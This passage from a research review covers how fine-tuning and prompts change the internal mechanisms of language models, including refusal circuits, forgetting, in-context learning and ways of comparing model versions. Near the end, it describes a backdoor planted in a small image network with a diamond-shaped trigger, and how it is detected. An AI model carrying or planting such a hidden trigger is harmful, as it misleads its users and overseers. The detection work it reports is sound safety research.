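| Attention swap with two new kinds of cue | Every control below 0.3 | One Tulu control reached 0.47 |
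| Scaling attention to the cue in all layers | M of at least 0.6 in all four tests | One Tulu test reached 0.51 |
| Scaling attention in the readers only | M of at least 0.6, with controls below half of that effect | About 0.37 in OLMo and nothing in Tulu |
| Swapping only the content that heads copy | M below 0.3 | 0.33 and 0.38 in Tulu |
| Readers' attention to the hinted letter, on the published cues | A clear rise after reinforcement learning | No clear rise in Tulu |

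The failure in the first row matters most. The controls were swaps in randomly chosen layers, and the two successful ones both included layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer. Swapping that layer alone gave an M of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as swapping the six chosen layers. For each family, Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new control sets that avoided the whole circuit, and all stayed below 0.3. But they had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions, so their explanation still has to be tested on new ones. The results better support the claim that reinforcement learning acts through this general part of the network than the claim that it acts through six particular layers.

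Changing the readers' attention in Tulu had no effect on its answers, which also fits poorly with the simple explanation that the model just attends more to the hint. Something else in the middle layers must matter too. The study gives strong evidence that post-training did not build this circuit, but it does not show what else changed around it.

### When the model cannot yet do the task

Wang and colleagues looked for reorganisation in tasks that a model does badly before fine-tuning, where it seemed most likely. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 18% to about 79% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, and from 16% to about 92% on continuing number sequences. At several checkpoints, they searched for a circuit that kept 5% of the connections between components.

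They tracked the components (nodes) and the connections (edges) separately, using

change rate = average number that enter or leave between checkpoints / number in the initial circuit.

A circuit that starts with 1,000 edges and gains or loses an average of 200 between checkpoints has a change rate of 20%. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and late layers. The early layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar in two larger models and with several fine-tuning methods, including one that updates every weight. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components into a new circuit.

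Edges change more than nodes partly because a node leaves a circuit only when it loses all its selected edges. If the search replaces nine of an attention head's ten selected edges, the head still counts as unchanged.

Some of the change could also be search noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues got noticeably different circuits when they repeated a search on an unchanged Pythia model. They used a different task and search method, but the change rate isn't adjusted for this kind of noise. Noise can't easily explain all of the change, though, because the changes became smaller as fine-tuning went on, whereas random differences between searches should have stayed about the same.

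Wang and colleagues also gave larger LoRA additions to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. With the same number of trained weights, accuracy on number sequences was 92% for the chosen layers and 82% for the random ones. The edge changes therefore seem to mark layers where learning matters.

None of this establishes a mechanism shift in the strict sense. The model gave mostly wrong answers before fine-tuning and mostly right ones after, so its internal route was bound to change. A more informative comparison would use only the problems the model could already solve and check whether it still solves them the same way.

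### The same correct answers before and after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) used that kind of filter in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They compared four pairs of models with about seven billion weights each, one from before the last stage of training and one from after, and kept only the mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved. They then estimated how much the loss would change if each connection were removed, and called the average size of these estimates *activation intensity*.

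In three of the pairs, the last stage was *online* reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. Intensity mostly rose in these pairs. On school-level word problems, using the longest stretches of text, it rose by 13% in one pair and 20% in another. Importance also spread more evenly over the connections, and the pattern varied more from problem to problem. In the remaining pair, which used DPO, intensity on the same problems fell by 1%.

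Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training explores many solutions to each problem and so strengthens connections that earlier training left little used. This would fit the adjustment view, with the old network used more broadly. But they calculated each model's scores from its own text. If two models solve the same problem with different written steps, their scores will differ even if the same mechanism produced both texts. The contrast between training methods is also tentative, because only one pair used DPO, and it came from a different model family from two of the others.

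Whether a fine-tuned model looks changed can depend on the measure used. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Chopra then described the same activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. The before and after descriptions had a similarity of only 0.56.

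Both numbers are correct. A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can turn many features on or off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe the fine-tuned model less well. Tools for comparing two versions of a model have to deal with this problem.

### Refusal trained in three ways

If fine-tuning only adjusted existing mechanisms, the training method might make little difference to the resulting mechanism. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this by teaching the same base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, training on examples that also contained reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

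They first looked at the *refusal direction*, which they calculated at each layer as

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each method changed this direction from the base model's, and the new direction differed between methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was strongest in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

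A different direction could reflect a new encoding of the same information, so it doesn't by itself show a different mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used patching to measure how much individual components affect refusal. In the table, positive numbers mean that a component promotes refusal, and negative numbers mean that it suppresses refusal.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
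| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread over all tested components | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Spread over all tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs, promoting refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | Late MLPs, such as layer 32 (+0.48) |

Training with reasoning stands out from the other methods in every row, although in Qwen the MLPs dominate under every method. Some of the finer differences are less certain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was stable after training with reasoning (correlation 0.93) but not after plain fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). Repeating the test on an unchanged Gemma model also altered its response to 7% of the harmless prompts.

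The models differ in behaviour as well as mechanism, so they don't show one behaviour produced by several mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that look suspicious. Gemma refused 36% of them after plain fine-tuning, 32% after ORPO and under 1% after training with reasoning. The reasoning-trained version, which had the unusual circuit, therefore also behaved unusually. The models also differed in how often they refused harmful requests. Isolating a difference in mechanism would require repeating the patching on requests that all the versions refuse.

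The methods also used different data. Plain fine-tuning and training with reasoning used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 from a safety dataset. The comparison between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning is cleaner, and their circuits differ in all three models.

In Llama, the head that dominates after plain fine-tuning suppresses refusal under all three methods, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. This suggests that some of the original mechanism survives even here. Each method may have given an inherited component a different weight and added its own influences around it.

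### Fast suppression, slow drift

The conflicting results may partly reflect when researchers examined their models. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked fine-tuning long after the outputs had settled. They trained transformers on an artificial language whose sentences are generated by a hierarchy of rules. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions. Fine-tuning used sentences with only three of them, so the model had to stop producing the others but had nothing new to learn.

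The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but when one appeared earlier in a sentence, the model still treated it as equivalent to a permitted expansion and predicted the rest of the sentence correctly. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning, at about the same time as the internal representations of the two kinds of expansion began to separate.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by the way training moves the weights. Suppression comes from a steady push, so after t updates at learning rate η a weight has moved a distance proportional to ηt. The later loss comes from random variation between batches of training examples. These updates partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore proportional to

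- d/η for the steady push
- (d/η)² for the random movement.

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as long and the later deterioration of the representations take nine times as long. Results at three learning rates fitted both predictions. In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss function so that it stopped penalizing unwanted outputs once they were rare enough. The representations still deteriorated on the same schedule, which rules out continued suppression as the cause. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented the deterioration.

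A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone showed a similar separation. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, but its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after that. The model recovered French immediately if it was added back to training before the deterioration began, but relearned it much more slowly if it was added back later. Two larger models for writing code showed the separation only in some cases.

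This helps explain the wrapper. Jain and colleagues' models recovered old abilities quickly, as expected if fine-tuning had stopped before the slow loss began, and the exceptions appeared at higher learning rates. The slow loss also means that a model can keep changing internally after its outputs have stopped changing, which matters for any probe fitted before or during fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues' account covers only fine-tuning that narrows what a model does. When they introduced new rules instead, the model went through phases of forgetting and relearning that they have not yet explained.

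### What decides the outcome

The distance between the new task and the model's existing abilities seems to matter a lot. Base models already followed cues in plain text, and a few hundred unrelated examples were enough to carry that behaviour into the chat format. Pythia could not do most of the mathematics problems, and many more of its connections changed. But these studies used different measures, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the task. Jain and colleagues varied the distance directly. Their model relied on the shortcut when it had barely practised counting b's. With more practice, it learned to count them properly, provided that some of the fine-tuning examples broke the pattern. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse an old ability even when it is the wrong one for the task.

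The amount of training matters too, but the number of examples or steps is a poor measure of it. On Luo and colleagues' account, a tenfold increase in the learning rate makes the slow loss of the old mechanism happen in a hundredth of the steps. A short, aggressive fine-tuning run could therefore damage an old mechanism more than a long, gentle one. Weight decay can also make this loss happen sooner. A developer can help preserve the old mechanism by using a low learning rate or a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.

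The effect of the training method is less certain, because researchers have rarely changed the method on its own. Meta's assistant and the final Tulu assistant start from the same Llama base model, yet in tests by Gupta and colleagues, a cue raised the wrong option's probability by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's assistant. The two developers used different data as well as different training stages, so either could explain the gap. The best evidence that method matters is that refusal circuits change when the training examples include reasoning, but those examples were also longer, and the model's behaviour changed too.

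To test whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or adjusts old ones, researchers could train one base model by several methods, using the same prompts and changing the weights by the same total amount. They would then compare the circuits only on inputs where every version gives the same answer, and test whether a circuit from one version works in another. If a circuit failed to transfer, that would be evidence that the training method had built a different mechanism. If the circuits transferred and differed only in strength, that would support the view that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms.

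## When does a model answer from the prompt and when from its weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model's route by changing its weights, but a prompt can change the route without changing the weights. The alternative to in-context learning is *in-weights learning*, in which training stores an association in the weights, so the model can use it whatever the prompt contains.

Suppose a model has to continue the sequence K 7 M 2 K. The two-head circuit for repeated patterns gets the answer, 7, from the prompt. A *previous-token head* records which token came before each position, and a later *induction head* uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier K and copy it. This works even if the model has never seen K next to 7 before. But if 7 always followed K in training, the model could also give 7 from its weights and ignore the first four tokens, and the answer alone would not show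 which route it took.

### A task with two solutions

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained an image of a handwritten character and its label, a second image and its label, and then a query image to label. The query always showed the same character as one of the first two images, though usually in a different drawing. There were 12,800 characters, and each kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching pair or store the labels in its weights.

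Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy doesn't show which one a model is using. Singh and colleagues used four test sets to tell them apart. In the examples below, training has always paired image X with label 24, Y with 25, V with 30 and W with 31. The query is another drawing of X.

| Sequences | Pairs in the prompt | Correct answer | What produces it |
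| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | X:24, Y:25 | 24 | Copying or memory |
| In-context test | X:0, Y:1 | 0 | Copying from the matching pair |
| In-weights test | V:30, W:31 | 24 | Memory alone |
| Hybrid test | V:24, W:31 | 24 | Memory, with or without help from the labels in the prompt |
| Flip test | X:25, Y:24 | 25 | Copying from the matching pair |

The Flip test shows which strategy is in charge. A network that copies from the matching pair answers 25, and one that relies on the pairing from training answers 24. Accuracy near 100% means that the prompt decides the answer, and accuracy near 0% means that memory does. (The paper prints the flipped pairs as "Y:25 X:24", which only reverses their order, but its description requires X:25 and Y:24.)

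### From copying to a hybrid

The network learned to copy from the prompt first, and its Flip accuracy rose close to 100%. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it did better than chance on both the in-context and the hybrid tests, so both strategies were present. Meanwhile, Flip accuracy fell past 50% towards zero. Guessing could also produce a score of 50%, but the above-chance results on the other two tests rule that out.

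With the strategy that took over, the network had learned which label belongs to each character, but it could use that knowledge only to choose between labels in the prompt. At the end of training, it chose the correct label from the two in the prompt 98.7% of the time on the hybrid test. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, it gave that label only 0.08% of the time, even after a much longer run (chance is 0.008%). Singh and colleagues call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*. "The hybrid" is a shorter name for it.

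### The second layer stays while the first changes role

To find what had changed inside the network, Singh and colleagues swapped weights between checkpoints. They first put the final checkpoint's second layer into every earlier checkpoint. Except at the very start of training, each checkpoint behaved almost as it had with its own second layer. Checkpoints that copied from the prompt kept copying, even though their new second layer came from a network that used the hybrid.

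They then did the reverse, fixing the first layer at one checkpoint and taking the second from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint. The change of strategy therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

The attention patterns suggest that the two phases differ in the first layer. During the copying phase, the first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the image just before it. Later they attend to the label itself. In both phases, the second layer compares the query with what each label's position holds and copies the label that matches best.

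In the Flip example, the position of label 25 at first holds information about image X, so the query matches it and the answer is 25. After the change, the position of label 24 holds something that resembles X, because training paired label 24 with X, so the answer is 24. Singh and colleagues think the first layer learns to turn each label into a typical image of its character, but they could not check this directly.

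A one-layer network can also learn the hybrid, though it never learns to copy from the prompt. The two-layer network still came to depend on both layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer copies lowered accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 59.3%, and removing its contribution to what the second layer matches against lowered it to 57.5%.

### Why the strategies both help and hinder each other

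The network ends up using the hybrid, so it is puzzling that it learns to copy at all. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on sequences in which each character's label changed from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work. It learned very little for a long time, but learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the original network. The network therefore learns to copy more easily when the hybrid also works, because progress towards the hybrid builds a layer that copying needs.

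That second layer came from a network that had once copied from the prompt, which might explain why it helped. The researchers therefore repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Layers taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences still allowed copying to develop, but earlier and later ones did not. The later ones had probably become too specialised.

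The strategies compete in the first layer, where a head that attends more to a label has less attention left for the image before it. The order in which they form also matters. When Singh and colleagues let the hybrid form fully and then switched to the original training data, copying never appeared. It also never appeared with only 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, probably because the hybrid formed too fast.

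They reproduced the rise and fall of copying with a simple loss function:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α|a|²|d|².

E₁ is the error of the copying circuit, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid. The copying circuit and the hybrid share some parts, but each also has a part of its own, a for the copying circuit and d for the hybrid. The last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, a contains 20 numbers and d contains 160, so the copying circuit forms first.

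Whether copying persists depends on μ. If μ is 0.1, a perfect copying circuit (E₁ = 0) still leaves a loss of 0.1 × E₂, so training keeps improving the hybrid, and the last term eventually drives *a* to zero. If μ is zero, a perfect copying circuit removes the first term, and copying persists.

In the real task, copying has a small disadvantage of this kind, because it must match two different drawings of a character, whereas the hybrid matches a drawing to a label that never changes. When Singh and colleagues removed the disadvantage by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query, copying persisted. With the same change, copying also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs. This is weaker evidence, because copying faded so slowly in the larger model that it had not disappeared even without the change.

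### The same contest on other tasks

Copying and memory also compete when a network has to predict the next item in a random sequence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which each item was one of ten states. They generated each sequence from a table that gave the probability of each state following the current one, and they varied the number of tables used in training.

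The network can predict the next state by counting which states have followed the current one in the prompt. In A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C once, so B gets a probability of about two-thirds. The network can also identify which training table produced the sequence and predict from that table's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. Like the hybrid, this strategy needs both the prompt and the weights. Each strategy also has a simpler version that uses only how common each state is, which makes four in all.

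With fewer than about 94 tables, the network memorised them without ever learning to count which state follows which. With more, it counted first and later relied on memory instead. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 tables counting would last indefinitely, because the network could no longer store the tables reliably. They inferred this limit from the length of the counting phase, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tables. Going from 1,000 tables to 4,000 would make the phase four times as long.

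The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which table was in use, the threshold rose tenfold. They attribute this to feedback, since the circuit that already predicts better gains more influence on the output and so learns faster.

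The two strategies share a different part of this network than they do in Singh and colleagues' network. Here the first layer records the previous state under both strategies, while the second layer changes from looking for earlier occurrences of the current state to averaging over the whole sequence. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with the average from another table's sequence, the network made its predictions from the other table, which confirmed that the average identifies the table.

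In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) found the same dependence on variety in a task where the network classifies points on a sphere. When the training prompts used only two sets of class boundaries, the network memorised them straight away. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, it first learned from the prompt and then lost that ability. With 512 or more, it largely kept that ability. The networks also learned from the prompt by two different routes. Most attended to the examples most like the query and copied their labels, while others attended to the least similar examples and ruled out their labels.

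### Copying heads and task heads in language models

An induction head cannot complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt. The examples only identify the task, and the answer has to come from the weights. Researchers have linked this ability to *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, then insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

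*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Each prompt gave ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than ablating induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads scored high on both measures, so the researchers ablated each kind again while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads.

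They attribute the earlier emphasis on induction heads mainly to a different measure of in-context learning. Earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which depends more on copying.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed the other way. Learning induction might therefore help heads develop the more abstract mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may have kept some induction and added other functions, which would also lower their induction scores.

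A training experiment suggests that a model doesn't need a full set of induction heads first. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-weight model but ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 32% of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model could repeat a random sequence only 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

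The altered model still learned tasks such as naming capitals from examples, at about the same point in training as the ordinary one. Across 34 such tasks, its accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never included the answer to the new case, the altered model did better than the ordinary one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. It also formed function-vector heads. But one head still matched patterns strongly, so the experiment can't rule out a small role for induction.

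The two mechanisms may also be related. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that copy whole concepts rather than single tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that function vectors come from a form of induction over abstract variables.

### How far the small-model results carry over

Something like the hybrid may exist in large models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) studied models with 3 billion to 34 billion weights on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. It found one group of heads that recognises the possible labels and another that favours the right one.

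Ablating the first group cut the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the second group left most answers in the set but made many of them wrong. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the first group. A model could therefore take the permitted labels from the prompt and its understanding of "positive" from its weights, as the hybrid does. But Yang and colleagues did not run a Flip test, so their results only suggest this parallel with the hybrid.

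They found that ablating induction heads also stops the model from recognising the labels, probably because their ablation included heads that play both roles. This would explain the apparent conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding.

There is less evidence that in-context learning fades in language models. The Pythia models' accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt kept rising until the end of training. This is what we would expect from the small experiments when the data is varied, since no model can memorise everything in its training text. The prompt-based route is more likely to fade during fine-tuning on a narrower task. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with randomly chosen examples in their prompts soon used the examples less and relied more on their weights. Models trained with examples similar to the question relied least on their weights, though they also copied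 labels more. Identical images had a similar effect in Singh and colleagues' task.

The change of role in Pythia's heads also resembles what happened in the small network's first layer, but Yin and Steinhardt tracked scores and did not swap weights between checkpoints. The small experiments show that two strategies can share parts and replace one another while the answers stay the same, but they don't show which strategy a large model uses for a given question.

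### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Once training has ended, the text in the prompt can still change how a model processes a question, just as a few turns of ordinary dialogue activated the cue-following heads in Llama's base model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights. They gave it yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. They then measured

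margin = the sum over questions of (probe score of the true answer − probe score of the false answer).

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, it subtracts 3.

In the first experiment, a user told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to reverse its answers. After a few exchanges the margin became negative, meaning the probe rated false answers as true. The probe might only have learned to detect the expected answer, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day prompts included.

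Even the refitted probe failed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it makes claims about spiritual energy and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations, while its accuracy on questions about spiritual energy fell from 78% to zero.

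This is weak evidence for a mechanism shift in the strict sense, because the direction reversed on questions where the answers also changed and stayed the same where the answers mostly did. The probe may always have tracked what the current speaker would say, which matches the truth only when the speaker is truthful.

Other results support this reading. When the model read a script in which two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, the direction reversed as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken part. Replaying a conversation from another model worked as well, so the model did not need to have written its side itself. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

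Lampinen and colleagues also pushed the activations along a fixed direction before the model answered. In some cases, the same push had opposite effects on the answer at different points in a conversation. So the effect of an intervention, like the reading of a probe, can depend on the preceding conversation even when the weights are fixed. The mechanism behind the reversals is still unknown, and because these tests used different token positions from the probe experiments, they don't show that the factuality direction itself causes the answers.

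## How can two versions of a model be compared from the inside?

Many of the tests described so far require prior knowledge of how the model does the task. A transfer test requires a known circuit, a progress measure such as restricted loss requires knowing the algorithm the model ends up learning, and test sets or weight swaps that separate two strategies require knowing both strategies. A developer who has just updated a model may have none of this knowledge and still want to know whether anything inside it has changed. More general methods compare the two versions' activations, weights or features, or move internal states from one version into the other.

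### Comparing activations

The usual approach is to run both versions on the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. This can't be done neuron by neuron for separately trained networks, because the fifth neuron in one has no special connection to the fifth neuron in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which instead compares how each network relates the inputs to one another:

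1. Run the same n inputs through both versions. Record one layer's activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract the average from every column.
2. Within each version, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This shows how similarly that version represents any two inputs.
3. Measure how well the two sets of dot products match, ignoring their overall size.

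For linear CKA, the most widely used form, the result is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means that both versions have the same pattern of similarities, and 0 means that their activations are uncorrelated.

CKA stays the same if you reorder the neurons, rotate the activations, or scale them all by the same factor. It changes if you scale some directions more than others, even if the computation stays the same. In the adding network from the first section, doubling the first hidden unit changed only the encoding. But if the two inputs are independent and have equal variance, CKA between the old and new activations is 5/√34, or about 0.86, rather than 1.

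The score also depends on which inputs are tested. If they all have the same second number, only the first unit varies. CKA is unaffected by that unit's scale, so the same two networks now score 1.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, unless some inputs are redundant. This is why they made CKA sensitive to unequal stretching. A researcher who suspects a simple recoding can still fit a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and check it on fresh inputs.

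However, some changes of encoding are not linear. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron responds to half the circle. All four preferred directions can be rotated together by any angle, and a suitable readout still recovers the represented direction perfectly.

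When the set starts at 0°, north, east, south and west each activate a single neuron, so their representations don't overlap. When it starts at 45°, each activates two neurons equally and shares one with each neighbouring direction. On these four directions, linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82. No linear map converts one code exactly into the other for every possible direction, because the neurons switch on and off at different angles.

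Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that ordinary training can make such codes drift, so their pattern of similarities keeps changing while the network does the same job. The codes are interchangeable only if all directions are equivalent in the task.

CKA can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved one class further from the rest without crossing any class boundary. CKA soon fell to almost zero, although the same linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the pictures correctly. Moving a single picture far enough had a similar effect.

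They then retrained a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen for pairs of its layers. When plotted, the scores formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, yet accuracy never fell more than 0.6 points below the original 85.9%.

A high CKA score can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned to classify images with one that had memorised random labels. The two networks' early layers had a high CKA score, although the filters in those layers looked completely different.

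The choice of inputs can change the result of a comparison more than the effect being measured. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used a relative of CKA to compare 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. Trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher than simple sound measurements. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average, while changing the number of vowels moved it by only 0.005. The ranking of the models was robust to these choices, but comparisons between languages were not. A comparison of two model versions should therefore use several sets of inputs and include a repeat on an unchanged model.

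### Comparing weights

Comparing weights avoids having to choose inputs. The simplest method is to write each network's weights as one list and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, but this fails when neurons change places. In the adding network, the first hidden unit has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). Swapping the units gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network still adds the same numbers in the same way, but the cosine similarity of the lists 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0 is zero. Neurons rarely swap places between neighbouring checkpoints, so the method works better for those than for separately trained networks.

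*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes *tensor similarity*, which solves this problem for networks built only from additions and multiplications. The basic part of these networks is a *bilinear layer*, in which each hidden unit h computes two weighted sums of the inputs, with weights Lₕ and Rₕ, and multiplies them. The layer adds up these products using output weights Dₕ.

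Suppose such a layer has to multiply two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It could do so in any of these ways:

- **Layer A** has one unit, which computes x₁ × x₂.
- **Layer B** has one unit, which computes x₂ × x₁.
- **Layer C** has two units, which compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². It subtracts the second from the first and divides by 4.

The comparison then takes three steps:

1. *Multiply out the weights.* Each layer's output is a sum of terms Aⱼₖxⱼxₖ, where Aⱼₖ is the sum of DₕLₕⱼRₕₖ over the hidden units. In layer A, A₁₂ is 1 and the other entries are 0. In layer B, A₂₁ is 1 and the others are 0. The cosine similarity of these two tables is still zero.
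2. *Symmetrise the tables.* Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, only the total of A₁₂ and A₂₁ affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average gives ½ and ½ for layers A and B. Layer C already has ½ and ½.
3. *Calculate the similarity of the functions.* If a(x) and b(x) are the two outputs and E is the average over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, the similarity is E[a(x)b(x)] / √(E[a(x)²] × E[b(x)²]). The averages follow exactly from the symmetrised tables, so nobody has to run the networks on any data.

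All three layers score 1 against one another. A layer that computes x₁x₂ + x₁² scores 0.5 against each of them, because the average product of the two layers' outputs is 1, their average squared outputs are 1 and 4, and 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5.

### What tensor similarity found

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer to add modulo 113 and compared its checkpoints with one another. The checkpoints fell into three groups, which matched the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution. The network kept changing after its accuracy on new pairs had jumped, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. The researchers could see this without identifying the rotation algorithm, but the comparison didn't show which algorithm the network had learned.

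In one study of forgetting, a network that reads house numbers first learned the digits 0 to 4, then gained one digit at a time until it knew all ten. It was next trained without 9s until it forgot them, and then with 9s again. The part of the comparison that covers only the output for 9 separated the stages cleanly. Checkpoints from before the network learned 9 resembled those from after it forgot 9, and both had a similarity near zero to the checkpoints that knew 9. CKA on the outputs showed the same pattern much more weakly.

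A third experiment is closest to a mechanism shift, because behaviour on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. For each method, they measured how much more similar checkpoints were within the "before" and "after" groups than between them:

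| Comparison | Gap between before and after |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Testing on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but an investigator would have to know about the diamond already. An investigator who didn't know about it could calculate tensor similarity for each of the ten outputs and look for the one that stands out.

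The method works only on networks made of polynomial parts, which excludes most leading models. Such networks can perform nearly as well as ordinary transformers, but the largest one tested had two layers and under three million weights.

The other limit is that a score of 1 shows that two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, but not that they compute it in the same way. Layer A multiplies, while layer C squares a sum and a difference, yet the score between them is 1. If training turned layer A into layer C, tensor similarity could not detect the mechanism shift.

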